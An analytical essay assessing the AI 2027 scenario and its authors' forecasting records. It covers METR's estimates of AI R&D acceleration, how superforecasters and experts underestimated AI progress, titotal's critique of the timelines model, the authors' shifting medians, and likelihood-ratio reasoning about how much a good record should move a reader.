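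Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate AI forecasts of the previous 18 months. He took the 70–90% figure from its authors, but he also compared the scenario with other forecasts, most of which had been too slow. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Compared with errors like these, real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace is a good result for AI 2027, especially since the scenario followed the year its authors thought most likely and their median estimates were later.

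### The newest evidence

In November 2026 the uplift result appeared to reverse, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

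Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. On this one measure, the pace multiplier would be about 1.25. The speed-up also surprised them, because in August even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of one that large by November below 4%. On this point, the original scenario was more accurate than the forecasts its authors made 16 months later with more evidence.

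This result is much less certain than a revenue figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the five-month lead probably disappears. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that some of the acceleration probably came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments.

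Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons in AI 2027 with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as those the companies reported. METR measures time horizons on benchmark tasks, which are less messy than real work, so AI 2027 could be right about the benchmark and still greatly overestimate what AI can do inside a company. Naam's comparison is hard to reconcile with a large speed-up in research at Anthropic, unless AI can produce one by doing many short tasks.

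Tadepalli pointed out that METR's estimate, even if right, covers only the automation of AI research. Automated research might not quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every other field, where collecting data may take much longer. AI 2027 predicts such AI in the second half of 2027, so nobody can check that prediction yet.

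## Does skill at short-range questions carry over to AGI timelines and takeoff?

Readers who trust AI 2027's remaining predictions because of the authors' records are assuming that people who forecast chip exports and benchmark scores well will also forecast AGI well.

There are decent reasons to doubt that skill at short-range questions carries over to AGI timelines and takeoff. A tournament forecaster answers dozens of questions a year and soon learns which answers were wrong, so she can correct bad habits. She can also often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. If eight of the last forty mergers of a certain size fell through, she can start at 20% and adjust. AGI will arrive at most once, so she can't forecast its date, see the result and try again, and people disagree about what would count as a similar case.

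Collier told Kokotajlo that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not experience the Industrial Revolution, and that she grows more sceptical the further a forecast departs from anything that has happened before. Kokotajlo answered that economists who reasoned this way two hundred years ago would have missed the Industrial Revolution. He added that a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. Economists who rule out growth above 10% a year are relying on recent history, but the growth rate itself has risen over the very long run. He's right that this choice takes judgement, but most tournament questions come with a fairly obvious trend or comparison, so success on them is weak evidence of how well someone makes that choice.

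Some critics add that AGI may require basic discoveries, such as how to make a model keep learning after its training ends, and that nobody has a good record of predicting when discoveries will happen. Kokotajlo accepts part of this. He has put the chance that the current approach to AI stalls within a few years at perhaps 30% or 40%, and guessed that heavy investment in the field would then produce the missing breakthroughs by 2035 or so. The critics ask why the breakthroughs couldn't come in 2070 instead. A good result in a forecasting tournament doesn't help much in choosing between those dates.

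### Evidence on long-range and AI forecasts

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, and his colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster over time. So long-range skill does exist in some fields. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and AI does not fit that description well.

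The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, is closer to the subject. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity up to 2100, and included many short-range questions that could be scored sooner. On the questions due by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both greatly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The institute found no clear relation between people's short-range accuracy and how much existential risk they expected.

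Newer forecasts show the same pattern. Many of the forecasts in Todd's October 2026 comparison came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. His prediction was well above the average for all three groups, but models had reached 53% a year before the deadline.

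Todd's explanation of his errors probably applies to the superforecasters too. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a mistake on AI, though splitting the difference between a long-run trend and a recent burst is sensible on most subjects, and tournaments reward it. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

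Knowing a lot about AI didn't reliably prevent such mistakes either. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two people Lifland had said he would defer to most, also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. By early March, a new model's was estimated at 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

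This evidence suggests that a tournament rank is a weak credential for forecasting AI. Someone who trusted Lifland in 2025 because Alexander called him a superforecaster trusted him for belonging to the group that went on to do worst. The same evidence also helps the authors, since they expected fast progress and it happened. Todd found that leaders of AI companies, whose forecasts many people dismissed as hype, were only a little too optimistic. Advances they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

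But the bullish forecasters' successes are not independent of each other. If AI in general advances faster than people expected, everyone with aggressive forecasts does well on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once, so dozens of good scores might reflect little more than one correct prediction about the overall pace. Todd's comparison also covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favors these forecasters.

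Benchmark questions also don't test one of the main disagreements about AGI. Epoch AI pointed out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. It called this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Two people who disagree in this way could make the same benchmark forecasts and get the same accuracy scores, even if their AGI timelines differ by decades.

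### Could readers rely on the model instead?

The authors' forecasting records matter much more because AI 2027's dates can't be derived from data alone. The authors published a computer model of when a superhuman coder would arrive, and some readers took it for an extrapolation of measured trends. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code and argued that the results depended largely on numbers the authors had picked. Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025) responded to him point by point and conceded several of his points.

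One of titotal's examples is a curve to which the authors gave about 40% of the probability. In it, the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. When somebody changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a 5.8% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2025. Mowshowitz agreed that something was wrong, although he thought the curve was only meant for AI that could already do tasks lasting several minutes. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last was the authors' guess, and the original model included no uncertainty about it.

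Another example is RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks on which Larsen and Kokotajlo later overestimated AI performance. The authors fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI would reach the top of the benchmark, but they entered their own dates into the model instead of the curve's result. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026. Lifland said the curve had informed these ranges, but they evidently still depended heavily on each forecaster's opinion.

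He accepted some of the criticisms, promised corrections and offered titotal a $500 bounty. But he didn't give way on the main point, arguing that there was no data on several factors that obviously mattered and that guessing at them was better than leaving them out. He called the model the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it let other people see where the dates came from. He also conceded that its many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it. One reader replied that he had never given much weight to the technical analysis, and had changed his mind only because people with a good record in AI forecasting had these intuitions.

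Mowshowitz countered that titotal was judging a forecast about human affairs by the standards of physics, and that the flaws affected the dates but not the general picture. People have to make decisions about AI whether or not a good model exists, and he thought an explicit estimate with reasons was better than a hunch. titotal was worried about those decisions because he had seen people "taking shoddy toy models seriously" and planning their lives around them. Mowshowitz is right that people still have to decide even if they refuse to forecast. But this defends the authors' opinions more than their model, and even he didn't adopt their dates. He found a superhuman coder in 2027 plausible, but his median was "substantially longer" than that.

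The team's newer model also depends on judgement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple version based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model puts the automated coder in May 2028.

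His figure of 2 for today's uplift was a compromise between sources that disagree widely. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably biased downwards, while responses to an Anthropic staff survey had averaged 4. If nothing else changes, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and in September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

The team ran the full model in three ways, based on uplift, time horizons and revenue, and got similar dates from each. Kokotajlo took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. It probably is, but the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. According to the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland guessed that his largest disagreement with Kokotajlo about the automated coder, beyond the model's explicit inputs,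 was "a pure vibes-level difference".

### How the authors' timelines have moved

Since publishing AI 2027, the two men have moved their dates later and then earlier. The milestones they forecast also changed, so the rows below are not directly comparable. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

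| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

By the end of 2025, both expected coding to be automated later than the date they had given in April for AGI. Mowshowitz attributed the first part of this shift to corrections to the model and somewhat disappointing AI releases. Several newspapers made the shift look larger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained that The Guardian, The Washington Post and others had compared the mode of its old forecast, 2027, with the medians of its new ones.

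The forecast dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including new measurements from METR and the sudden popularity of coding agents. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, a change supported by measurements. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, but mostly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

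In August 2026 Lifland still thought that 2030, his original median for the superhuman coder, looked better than the 2025 model's date of December 2028. That was a good reason to trust his judgement over the model until November, when he and his colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Their individual estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If they are right, the model's date was better than Lifland's, but neither date has arrived, so his could still prove closer.

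Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these two publish their reasons when they do. Revising in both directions is also healthier than Lifland's long run of revisions in one direction before 2025. The size of the November change is harder to defend. Its biggest cause was METR's report on Anthropic, which implied a speed-up that had been very unlikely under the team's model three months earlier. The team investigated what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. Simple extrapolations by the team gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027, and a later date when the runs also had to show a plausible speed-up for May 2026.

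Other informed people read the same report and changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many were only making changes they should have made months earlier, when the companies first described how fast they were moving.

Tadepalli criticized the staff polls that he and others had used to interpret METR's findings. Anthropic employees had reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. He calculated that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than losing its best models, and he doubted that its researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and their median answer implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

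Forecasters can reach very different dates depending on which company's survey they believe, and competition results and the 2021 essay are weak evidence of who chooses better. The authors' revisions look like honest responses to evidence that is still too limited to settle the date. Their medians for the automated coder moved by about a year and a half in the first months of 2026, so it would be unwise to plan around any single estimate.

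### How far should a good record move a reader?

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 essay should make her believe AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. He thought AI 2027 was arguably the easier forecast because it covered fewer years, but that it involved more technological change. The 2021 essay spanned the steps from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to chain of thought and then to agents. AI 2027 adds very large teams of agents, models that learn continuously, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion. He said people should generally expect this greater change to be harder to predict.

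That is a fair answer. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by a certain date, and then hears that a forecaster expects it by then. How much she should change her estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the forecaster is to make this prediction if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster would predict AGI by a certain date 60% of the time if it were coming by then and 20% of the time if it weren't. His prediction should triple a reader's odds, because 60% is three times 20%. If she started at 20%, or odds of 1:4, she should move to 3:4, or 43%. If he would make the prediction 40% of the time even when it was false, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and she should move only to 1.5:4, or 27%. If he would predict early AGI equally often whether or not it was coming, his prediction shouldn't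 change her estimate at all, however well he has done on other questions.

A second forecaster who agreed would raise her probability further. If both had a likelihood ratio of 3 and had worked separately, she could multiply the ratios to get 9, and her 20% would become 69%. She can't do that with Lifland and Kokotajlo, because they have been influencing each other's timelines since at least 2022.
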